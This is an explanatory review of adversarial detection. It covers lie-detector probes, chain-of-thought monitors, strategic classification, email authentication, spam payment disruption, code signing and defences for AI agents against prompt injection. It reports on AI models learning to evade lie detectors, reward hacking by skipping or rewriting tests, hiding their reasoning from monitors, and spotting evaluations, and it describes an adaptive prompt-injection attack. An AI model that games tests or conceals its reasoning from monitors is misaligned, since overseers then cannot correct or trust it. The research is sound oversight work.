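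In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training a model with the help of a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. They used about 65,000 pairs of honest and deceptive replies and mostly trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe helped simulated raters notice lies, and their ratings guided the training. The resulting model was largely honest under some conditions, but under others it deceived in over 85% of its replies, mostly without detection.

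They recommend four conditions that favour honesty:

- The detector should be accurate from the start, catching more than 90% of lies of the relevant kind.
- The model should learn from a fixed set of replies instead of trying out its own. With realistic detectors, this kept deception below 25%.
- Training should hold the model close to a trusted, honest version of itself.
- The developer should keep another detector out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

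Developers usually meet the third condition with a penalty. Training then maximises

reward − *β* × (distance from the honest model),

where the distance measures how differently the two models respond and a larger *β* makes straying more costly. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, raising *β* brought the deception rate close to zero.

It is uncertain whether this would work for the most capable models. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of *β*. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses, although probes tend to be more accurate on larger models. The experiments used one artificial dataset and models that had already been trained to be honest.

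### Are internal representations hard to change?

Some of the same researchers expect probes to withstand ordinary training better than monitors that read a model's output. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's deception team gives two reasons. First, internal representations are "load-bearing", meaning that a model uses them for many purposes, so suppressing one tends to damage the model's abilities, and learning an entirely new one late in training is difficult. Second, training normally rewards outputs and puts less pressure on the activations behind them.

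The second reason applies only while the probe isn't used to train the model. Once the probe's output affects the reward, training puts pressure on the activations too, and the 85% deception rate shows that a model can evade a probe under those conditions. The FAR.AI team says that lie detectors could help make models honest if they withstand this pressure, but that the research "is not there yet".

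Training can make a probe less accurate even if the training never uses the probe. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not use the probes. Jayabahu argues that the activations may still contain the truth when the score is below 0.5, but an operator relying on the old probe would still get wrong verdicts.

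Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models that hid a belief about the user's gender because a prompt told them to. Its median balanced accuracy was only 0.65 across all the models that had learned their hidden behaviour through training, even though the researchers fitted a new probe to each one. They think the fine-tuning itself may have made the lies harder to detect.

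The "load-bearing" argument may still hold for the model's knowledge of the facts, which it needs for other work. It is less clear that a model needs a single, stable signal that it is lying. Natarajan and colleagues found several such signals for different kinds of deception, and von Klinski and colleagues found probes relying on signs of obedience that a model could presumably do without. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors under adversarial pressure, and they consider training deceptive models directly against those detectors an important next step.

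## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers often have a second language model read this text along with the first model's actions and flag anything suspicious. This monitor needs only instructions on what to look for, not training examples or access to activations. A person can check a flag by reading the passage that triggered it.

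OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Training normally rewards or penalises the final answer, not the chain of thought, so the model has no incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. Training also reinforces whatever reasoning leads to good answers, so the text tends to contain steps that the model actually uses. A monitor can catch a model cheating on a test without a full record of how it reached its answer, as long as the text contains enough information to tell that it cheated.

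### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced models during training. The model worked as an agent on programming tasks and earned a reward if its code passed a set of automatic tests. It found that it could earn the reward on nearly every task by ending the run before all the tests had finished or by skipping tests. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task.

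The monitor was GPT-4o, which was older than the agent and weaker at programming. One version read only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also read its chain of thought. Both shortcuts left traces that a simple text search could find afterwards, so the team could check what each version had missed.

| What the monitor read | Runs ended early, caught | Skipped tests, caught | Both together | Share of flags that were correct |
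|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The agent often wrote down exactly what it was about to do, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". The other columns cover only two crude and very common shortcuts. The last column probably understates both monitors' performance, because it counts a flag as wrong if the agent was cheating in some other way. Baker and colleagues said they had found few hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not looked systematically.

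OpenAI's later study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, covered more kinds of behaviour, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate, the share of innocent items it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all items at random scores 0.25. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitoring worked very poorly on one test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily.

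### Penalising suspect reasoning

A developer could also use the monitor in training, by withholding the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent and a monitor that read only the chain of thought. They told the agent not to edit the tests that graded it, but didn't prevent it from doing so. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests and failed the original ones.

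Without the penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, but wrote about it openly. By halfway through, the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. With the penalty, the agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's true positive rate fell to nearly zero. In one example, the agent's reasoning reads like ordinary debugging until it rewrites a test so that any code would pass.

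As with probes, this can happen even if the model has no information about the detector. Suppose an agent can't solve a certain task honestly, cheats in 100 attempts, and the monitor flags 95 of them. Only the other five earn a reward, so training makes attempts like those five more common, until the agent usually writes its reasoning in ways the monitor misses.

Early in training, the penalty had only benefits. About a quarter of the way through, the rate of cheating that the monitor missed began to rise quickly. A developer could in theory stop training just before that point, but Baker and colleagues could identify it only because they had a separate measure of cheating. Without one, a developer would see the flags disappear, as they would if the agent had stopped cheating.

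The near-zero figure depends on the monitor being unable to see the agent's actions. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating went undetected only for that reason. They also thought that more complicated cheating might be harder to carry out without reasoning about it in the text.

Google has reported a similar but milder effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. The run was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention at all rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

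OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends that developers apply no strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought, and use extreme caution even with light pressure. But unrestricted reasoning may contain things a company wouldn't want to show its customers, so OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise it for them.

Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. If developers repair only the flawed tasks that the monitor uncovers, cheating that it misses can keep earning rewards in other flawed tasks. Penalising long answers to save money may also lead a model to reason more in its activations. Developers can also grade chains of thought by accident, as OpenAI has disclosed it did while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder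 to measure.

### Knowing about the monitor without training against it

A model can also learn from its prompt that a monitor exists. This reveals much less than training against the monitor does, and it helps the model only if the model can change what it writes.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. The test, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of cases in which the model's reasoning follows the instruction.

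The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They seem to have understood the instructions, because they often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking one and then kept breaking it. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised the scores, but the gains mostly disappeared on new types of instruction.

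Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten.

The low scores suggest that a model trying to hide a plan from a monitor would often fail, and might write about the attempt. But OpenAI describes the test as a proxy. It measures how well models follow a user's instructions about their reasoning, while the concern is that a model might hide an aim of its own. Avoiding a word is also different from concealing a plan, and models control some features of their writing better than others, so the test could overestimate or underestimate how well a model can hide its aims.

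The set of 13 models may also have left out an important exception. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Google released it before the test existed, and nobody knew about this control at the time.

Even a score of zero wouldn't make it safe to penalise suspect reasoning. In the 2025 experiment, training selected for concealment, so the agent didn't have to follow an instruction to hide anything.

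### Why hard tasks may need written reasoning

Deepfake makers could add blinks without giving up anything they wanted from the video. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may not be able to leave out its reasoning so easily, because it may need the reasoning to do the task. The paper's contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

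The argument rests on the fixed number of layers in most language models. Information moves only upwards through them while the model computes a token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. The model can then do at most 100 steps before it has to produce a token, so a calculation of 1,000 steps won't fit. If it writes down an intermediate result, however, it can read that result back in at the bottom layer and continue. Ten tokens would give it room for up to 1,000 steps. (Real layers don't correspond neatly to steps, and a single token can't hold much, so a real model would probably need to write a good deal more.)

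On a hard enough task, the chain of thought serves as the model's working memory. A model planning something complicated has to work through the plan in that text, so the monitor might still work even when the model knows about it.

That protection applies only if the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. A model may still write out its reasoning on easier tasks out of habit, but it doesn't need to, and more training could change the habit. The cheating in the penalty experiment was easy in this sense, since rewriting a test takes very little planning. The text also has to be readable, and Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that enough reinforcement learning could produce reasoning in a private language that no monitor understands.

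Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile, and advised developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew partly on interviews with 25 experts to describe how this and other foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. Seven months later, a follow-up from the same institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

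### Harder problems without visible reasoning

AISI measured how hard a competition mathematics problem models can solve without writing down any working. It rated each problem by the time a strong student would need. A model's time horizon is the difficulty, on this scale, at which it gets about half the problems right.

The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written reasoning, maths problems that take a student about 40 minutes, and that no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6. Both figures are estimates and only a rough guide to how much silent planning a model could do as an agent. But a more than sixfold rise is hard to attribute to measurement error, and it means many tasks that used to require written reasoning no longer do.

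OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looked for the causes and found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Improving those predictions is the main purpose of the first stage of training, so ordinary progress reduces monitorability even if nobody puts pressure on the chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the same relationship and called on all leading developers to publish their own figures.

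OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. One such change may be looping, in which a model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. In the example above, three passes through 100 layers would let the model take 300 steps without writing anything down. Forkast and draganover both report that Astra works this way. If so, the limit behind Korbak and colleagues' argument is partly a design choice, and developers have a commercial reason to relax it.

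Developers can also choose to make a model easier to monitor. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer is easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly, and can often roughly match its performance. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slightly lower performance a "monitorability tax".

### Better control over what is written

Models have also gained control over the text they do write. Forkast reports that the controllability score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to 60.9% for Astra, on fairly short reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only when they were explicitly instructed to do this, and gave no figures for how often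 it happens in ordinary use.

OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. In March, reinforcement learning had sharply reduced this control in one small model, so the effect probably depends on the kind of training. OpenAI calls silent reasoning and control over the text imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from both that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

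Direct measurements agree. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, at most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. AISI and OpenAI both found that recent models can sometimes evade a monitor when told to. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which suggests the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

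A model's knowledge of the monitor now seems to matter more than it did in March. Ifeng reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that they were being monitored. Models may also suspect monitoring without being told. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A developer therefore can't count on keeping the monitor secret.

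These changes make a drop in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and other tests support that conclusion, but a model that writes less about what it is doing could also draw fewer flags while behaving just as badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

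OpenAI made these results public itself. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the researchers who asked developers in 2025 to measure and report monitorability.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse on their own.

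Training might be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. If a model gives two answers equally often, reasoning that always settles which one is coming provides 1 bit of information, and reasoning unrelated to the answer provides none.

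This training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for getting past one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through different causes, including training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It is less clear how much the method would help with a model like Astra, which can solve hard problems without writing anything down. Its written reasoning could correctly predict its answer but leave out how the model reached it.

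## Evidence that is costly for the adversary to change

A model's written reasoning is good evidence when the task is too hard to do without it, because a model that leaves it out fails the task. Monotonic malware detectors and watermarks rely on a similar penalty, since removing an incriminating feature may break a program and removing a watermark may spoil a text. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, works out how large such a penalty must be to deter the adversary.

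### When a change is worth its cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school chose pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could fill their attics with unread books.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. The owner publishes a classifier *f*. Each person then sees *f* and may change their features from *x* to *x′* at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). The change is worth making only if

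*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) > *c*(*x*, *x′*).

The left side is the gain from the change in outcome. Hardt and colleagues count rejection as −1 and acceptance as +1, so people make any change that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses 0 for rejection and 1 for acceptance, so its limit is 1.

Suppose a high score is good, unlike in a spam filter, and only people who start with at least 5 points deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1 and each extra point costs 0.25, so anyone can buy up to 4 points to pass without a net loss. With a threshold of 5, everybody who starts with at least 1 point can pass. To keep out those who start below 5, the owner has to raise the threshold to 9.

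Honest people then bear a cost too. A deserving person who starts at 7 must spend 0.5 to gain two more points, and one who starts at 5 must spend the full value of passing. Milli and colleagues call the average cost to deserving people the social burden. If deserving people's scores are spread evenly from 5 to 13, half of them start below 9 and spend 0.5 on average, so the burden is 0.25 per deserving person. Milli and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural assumptions about costs, an owner who improves on the accuracy of the ordinary threshold always increases this burden. They recommend considering a compromise. For example, a threshold of 7 would let in undeserving people who start between 3 and 5, but no deserving person would spend more than 0.5.

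The best evidence costs an adversary a lot to fake but costs an honest person little to provide. If raising a score by one point costs dishonest people 0.5 and honest people 0.25, a threshold of 7 is enough to keep the dishonest out. But if a point also costs some honest people 0.5 and the threshold is 9, those who start between 5 and 7 can't profitably reach it, so they fail although they deserve to pass. Milli and colleagues show that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden in this way.

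The value of passing matters as much as the cost of faking the evidence. If passing is worth 10 instead of 1, it is worthwhile to fake up to 40 extra points. No threshold works if faking costs nothing, and even evidence that a spammer wouldn't bother to fake may give little protection against someone trying to rob a bank.

For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal classifier. The method uses the cost as the score and then adjusts the threshold, so changes that cost nothing don't affect the verdict. Removing a malware link, by contrast, is costly for a spammer who wants to infect computers, because the message loses most of its value. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier after only a little gaming, even when its estimates of the spammers' costs were well off. For costs in general,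 finding even a nearly optimal classifier can be computationally impractical.

The theory assumes that people know the classifier and respond to it perfectly. Like Kerckhoffs, *Strategic Classification* treats secrecy as unreliable protection, but it accepts that some classifiers may need secrecy to perform well. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends related work to people who only partly understand the classifier.

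### Gaming a measure or improving what it measures

Some people respond to a classifier by acquiring the quality it is meant to detect. If a school counts the books a family owns, parents can game the measure by buying books nobody reads, but those who read with their children may improve what it was supposed to measure. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can make improvement a better choice than gaming.

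Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. If only the test counts, the student does better by cheating. If both marks count equally, studying adds 4 points in total and cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

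This stops working if cheating and copying are easy enough. At 5 points an hour, the student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying. That gives the same marks and leaves 12 minutes to raise them further, however the teacher weights them. If studying adds *s*_T points an hour to the test mark and *s*_H to the homework mark, while cheating adds *c*_T and copying adds *c*_H, the teacher can get the student to do nothing but study only if

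*s*_T/*c*_T + *s*_H/*c*_H ≥ 1.

Faking the results of one hour's studying takes 1.33 hours when cheating and copying earn 3 points an hour, and 0.8 hours when they earn 5. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any scoring rule that never penalises better marks can bring about the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

A detector can combine features that honest behaviour produces together but an adversary has to fake separately. For example, better food brings a restaurant both good reviews and more visitors, but a restaurant that wants to fake them has to pay for each. Developers who train a model against a lie detector face a similar problem.

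### What email authentication proves

The basic email protocol lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, so forging one costs nothing. Three standards make forgery harder by letting the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish information that receiving servers can check:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the machine contacting it is on the list. The check applies to a return address that recipients don't normally see, and not to the "From" line.
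- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties these checks to the visible address. A message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line.

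DMARC also lets the domain's owner state how receivers should handle messages that fail, and ask for reports on the use of the domain. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes the owner's handling policy as a preference that receivers can take into account but don't have to follow. The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, put a revised DMARC on its Standards Track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Among other changes, owners can now set a policy for subdomains that don't exist.

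A message that passes these checks had the domain's technical authorisation, but the sender may still be dishonest. A spammer can register a new domain, perhaps a bank's with one letter changed, set up all three standards correctly and pass. A criminal who has taken over somebody's account also passes, as does one who gets a legitimate service to send the message, like the sender of the fake Jira notification in Virus Bulletin's test.

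Authentication makes it hard to impersonate a particular domain, but not to send spam. It also helps receivers keep a record of each domain's past behaviour, because other senders can't easily use its name. A new domain has no reputation, and building a good one takes time.

Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, although senders may set a DMARC policy that requests no action on failures. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep spam reports below 0.3% of messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft began requiring authentication from bulk senders to Outlook.com in May 2025.

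A spammer can easily meet the technical requirements. The limit on complaints is harder to game, because the most direct way to stay under it is to send mail that people want, which Kleinberg and Raghavan would count as improvement. But a spammer can also spread the mail across many domains and abandon each one when its reputation suffers.

### Banks that spammers could not easily replace

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of the spam business that spammers would find harder to replace than domains, many of which then cost under $1 each in bulk. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, traced those that led to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. Most of the shops belonged to affiliate programs, which handled the sales and paid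 the spammers a commission.

| What the business needed | How concentrated the supply was | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar handled almost 40% of the advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars to choose from |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hijacked machines, with prices from $30 a month |
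| Card payments | One bank handled over 60%, and three banks over 95% | Set-up fees, background checks and delay |

The spam business depended heavily on a few suppliers for more than one service, but only the banks were also hard to replace. Visa and MasterCard were the only card networks with enough Western customers, and few of their member banks would knowingly accept such risky business. A spammer who reworded every email and changed every domain would still receive money through the same bank.

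*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studies what happened when somebody blocked the payments. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and later that year brand owners began filing complaints against particular shops. An investigator placed a test order to find out which bank took the payment. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the account open. In nearly every case, the account went out of use within 30 days. This could cost a program over $1 million, because banks commonly held back 10% of its revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines.

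The researchers followed 40 affiliate programs for about two years and completed 429 orders. The table shows what happened to their next order after a program stopped using an account.

| Next order | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

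Complaints mostly forced programs to change banks, and didn't clearly stop them from selling. Counterfeit software may have been an exception. No further order succeeded after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages also suggest that the complaints hurt the trade. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in counterfeit software, and wrote a week later that all the programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign worked well because it targeted every software program and pursued each new account.

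Nearly all the software programs had closed, but two kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products, since only the owner of a brand could complain about it. Sellers of medicines replaced brand names with generic ones, or disguised their payments as purchases of cosmetics or groceries. The share of medicine payments with the wrong category rose from just over 10% in 2010 to close to 70% in the last two months of the study, despite the risk of large fines.

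Programs also tried to detect the investigators' test orders, so the investigators had to evade detection themselves. Programs telephoned new customers or asked for copies of identity documents and prescriptions. This drove away real customers too, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a 2016 talk by McCoy, described payment processors that filtered out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

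*Priceless* measured payments, not how much spam people received. Blocking card payments also does little against phishing, which doesn't need a merchant account, or against ransomware gangs that demand cryptocurrency.

### Charging computation for email

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every email. In a later version called hashcash, the computer combines the recipient's address and the time with a number, and feeds the result into a function whose output looks random. It keeps changing the number until the output begins with *k* binary zeros, which takes about 2^*k* attempts on average, but the receiver can check the answer in one. Someone who sends a few emails a day would hardly notice the extra work, while a spammer sending millions would need a great deal of computing power.

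Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, 2,000 messages would bring in the $2. To limit a computer to 2,000 messages a day, each puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds.

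The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and would need 43 minutes to solve the puzzles for them. The limit of 2,000 a day would let people send up to 33 times the average. This falls to about 8 times if spammers buy machines that solve the puzzles four times as fast as ordinary ones.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, and aimed for one spam for every 100 legitimate emails. To meet that goal, each hijacked machine could send only 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The average legitimate computer would need almost six hours a day for its 60 emails, and one that sent four times as many would be busy nearly around the clock. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton concluded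 that such puzzles would force many legitimate senders to send less mail.

The puzzles would burden the wrong people, because honest senders would pay for their own computing while spammers stole theirs. A July 2006 post on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, says that Dwork agreed hijacked machines made the idea unusable. It also describes a proposal to combine the puzzles with a record of each machine's past behaviour. Most machines send no mail directly, and one that suddenly starts is usually sending spam. The combination could make the puzzles harder for likely spammers than for established senders, but much of the detection would then depend on the machine's record.

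### Signed software and stolen certificates

Stolen resources also weaken code signing, which helps operating systems and security products decide which programs to trust. A software publisher gets a certificate from a company that checks its identity, and uses a private key to sign each program. Changing one byte of a program makes its signature invalid. A malware author can keep rewriting a file, but can't give the new versions a trusted publisher's signature without access to that publisher's key.

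A program's signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this file, but not that the program is harmless or that only the key's owner has the key. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, included components signed with keys stolen from the Taiwanese hardware companies Realtek and JMicron. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ leaked signing certificates stolen from the chipmaker Nvidia, and other attackers soon used them to sign malware. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

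The company that issued a certificate can revoke it after a theft, and the attacker then needs another. But somebody has to notice the abuse first, and revocation may stop legitimate programs signed with the same certificate from working. Since June 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep the keys for publicly trusted certificates in hardware designed to prevent copying. This makes theft harder, but attackers don't always need to steal a key. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, they inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and SolarWinds then signed the compromised software.

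### Limiting what an AI agent may do

The filters that look for hostile instructions in web pages and emails did badly against adaptive attackers, who can phrase the same instruction in many ways. The action the attacker wants is harder to change. Anyone trying to steal money through an AI agent has to get the agent to make a payment, however innocent the instructions look. Some newer defences therefore check the agent's actions instead of looking for hostile text.

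*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers stopped it by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text, not by getting better at recognising hostile text. Ordinary language has no fixed structure of this kind, so the newer defences put the restriction outside the model.

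The Progent system checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. In static tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL tracks where data came from and who may see it, and checks this before the agent acts. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the types CaMeL covers succeeded.

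Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent against an attacker who knew how it worked. Progent's checks follow fixed rules, but a language model writes the rules and can update them during a task. In the adaptive attack, the attacker described the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the table gives averages over three runs.

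| Application | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
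| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests that it wasn't very good. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They used a single handwritten template, with no automated search for better wording. Their company, LaunchSafe, also builds security tools of this type. The result is encouraging, but Progent has not been tested against anything like the searches and human competition that defeated the text filters.

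Progent also made the agent much less useful, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many language-model calls per task. Some of the protection on Slack may have come from the agent doing less. Reduced activity can't easily explain the banking result, where the agent completed as many tasks as before and the standard attack succeeded a tenth as often.

Limits on actions don't help when the harm is in the text itself, as in a misleading summary. They also don't work well for tasks where outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does, such as adding emailed meeting invitations to a calendar. Some systems ask the user to approve these actions, but users may stop reading the requests if there are too many.

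An attacker may also be able to cause harm using only permitted actions, a case Narisetty and colleagues did not test. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to transfer money, so an attacker might steal some by changing the account number on an invoice. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts would stop this, but it would also block the first payment to every new supplier.

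## Randomness, limited feedback and faster retraining

A detector that relies on evidence the adversary can easily change may still remain effective if the adversary can't find out which changes work, or can't use them for long. Its owner can restrict feedback, make some decisions at random, or retrain often enough that evasions soon stop working.

### Learning a filter from its verdicts

In the good word attacks, spammers needed to add far fewer words once they could send test messages. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied this kind of experimenting more generally. The adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can submit others to see whether they get through. Every change to the original spam makes it less useful to the adversary, who wants the most useful version that the filter will deliver. Finding that version doesn't require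 a complete copy of the filter.

Lowd and Meek imagine a filter that would be hard to attack because it delivers only two exact messages. An adversary who knows one of them can find the other only by guessing, and the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the number of features. The unknown message works much like a cryptographic key. However, the filter would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

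Linear filters, which add up weights as naive Bayes does, are much easier to beat. If the features are continuous, the minimum-cost evasion changes only one of them, whichever lowers the score most for its cost. Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can get as close as they like to this minimum with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features are words that are present or absent, and every change has the same cost, the adversary can always get within twice the minimum, even though it can be computationally hard to determine whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision.

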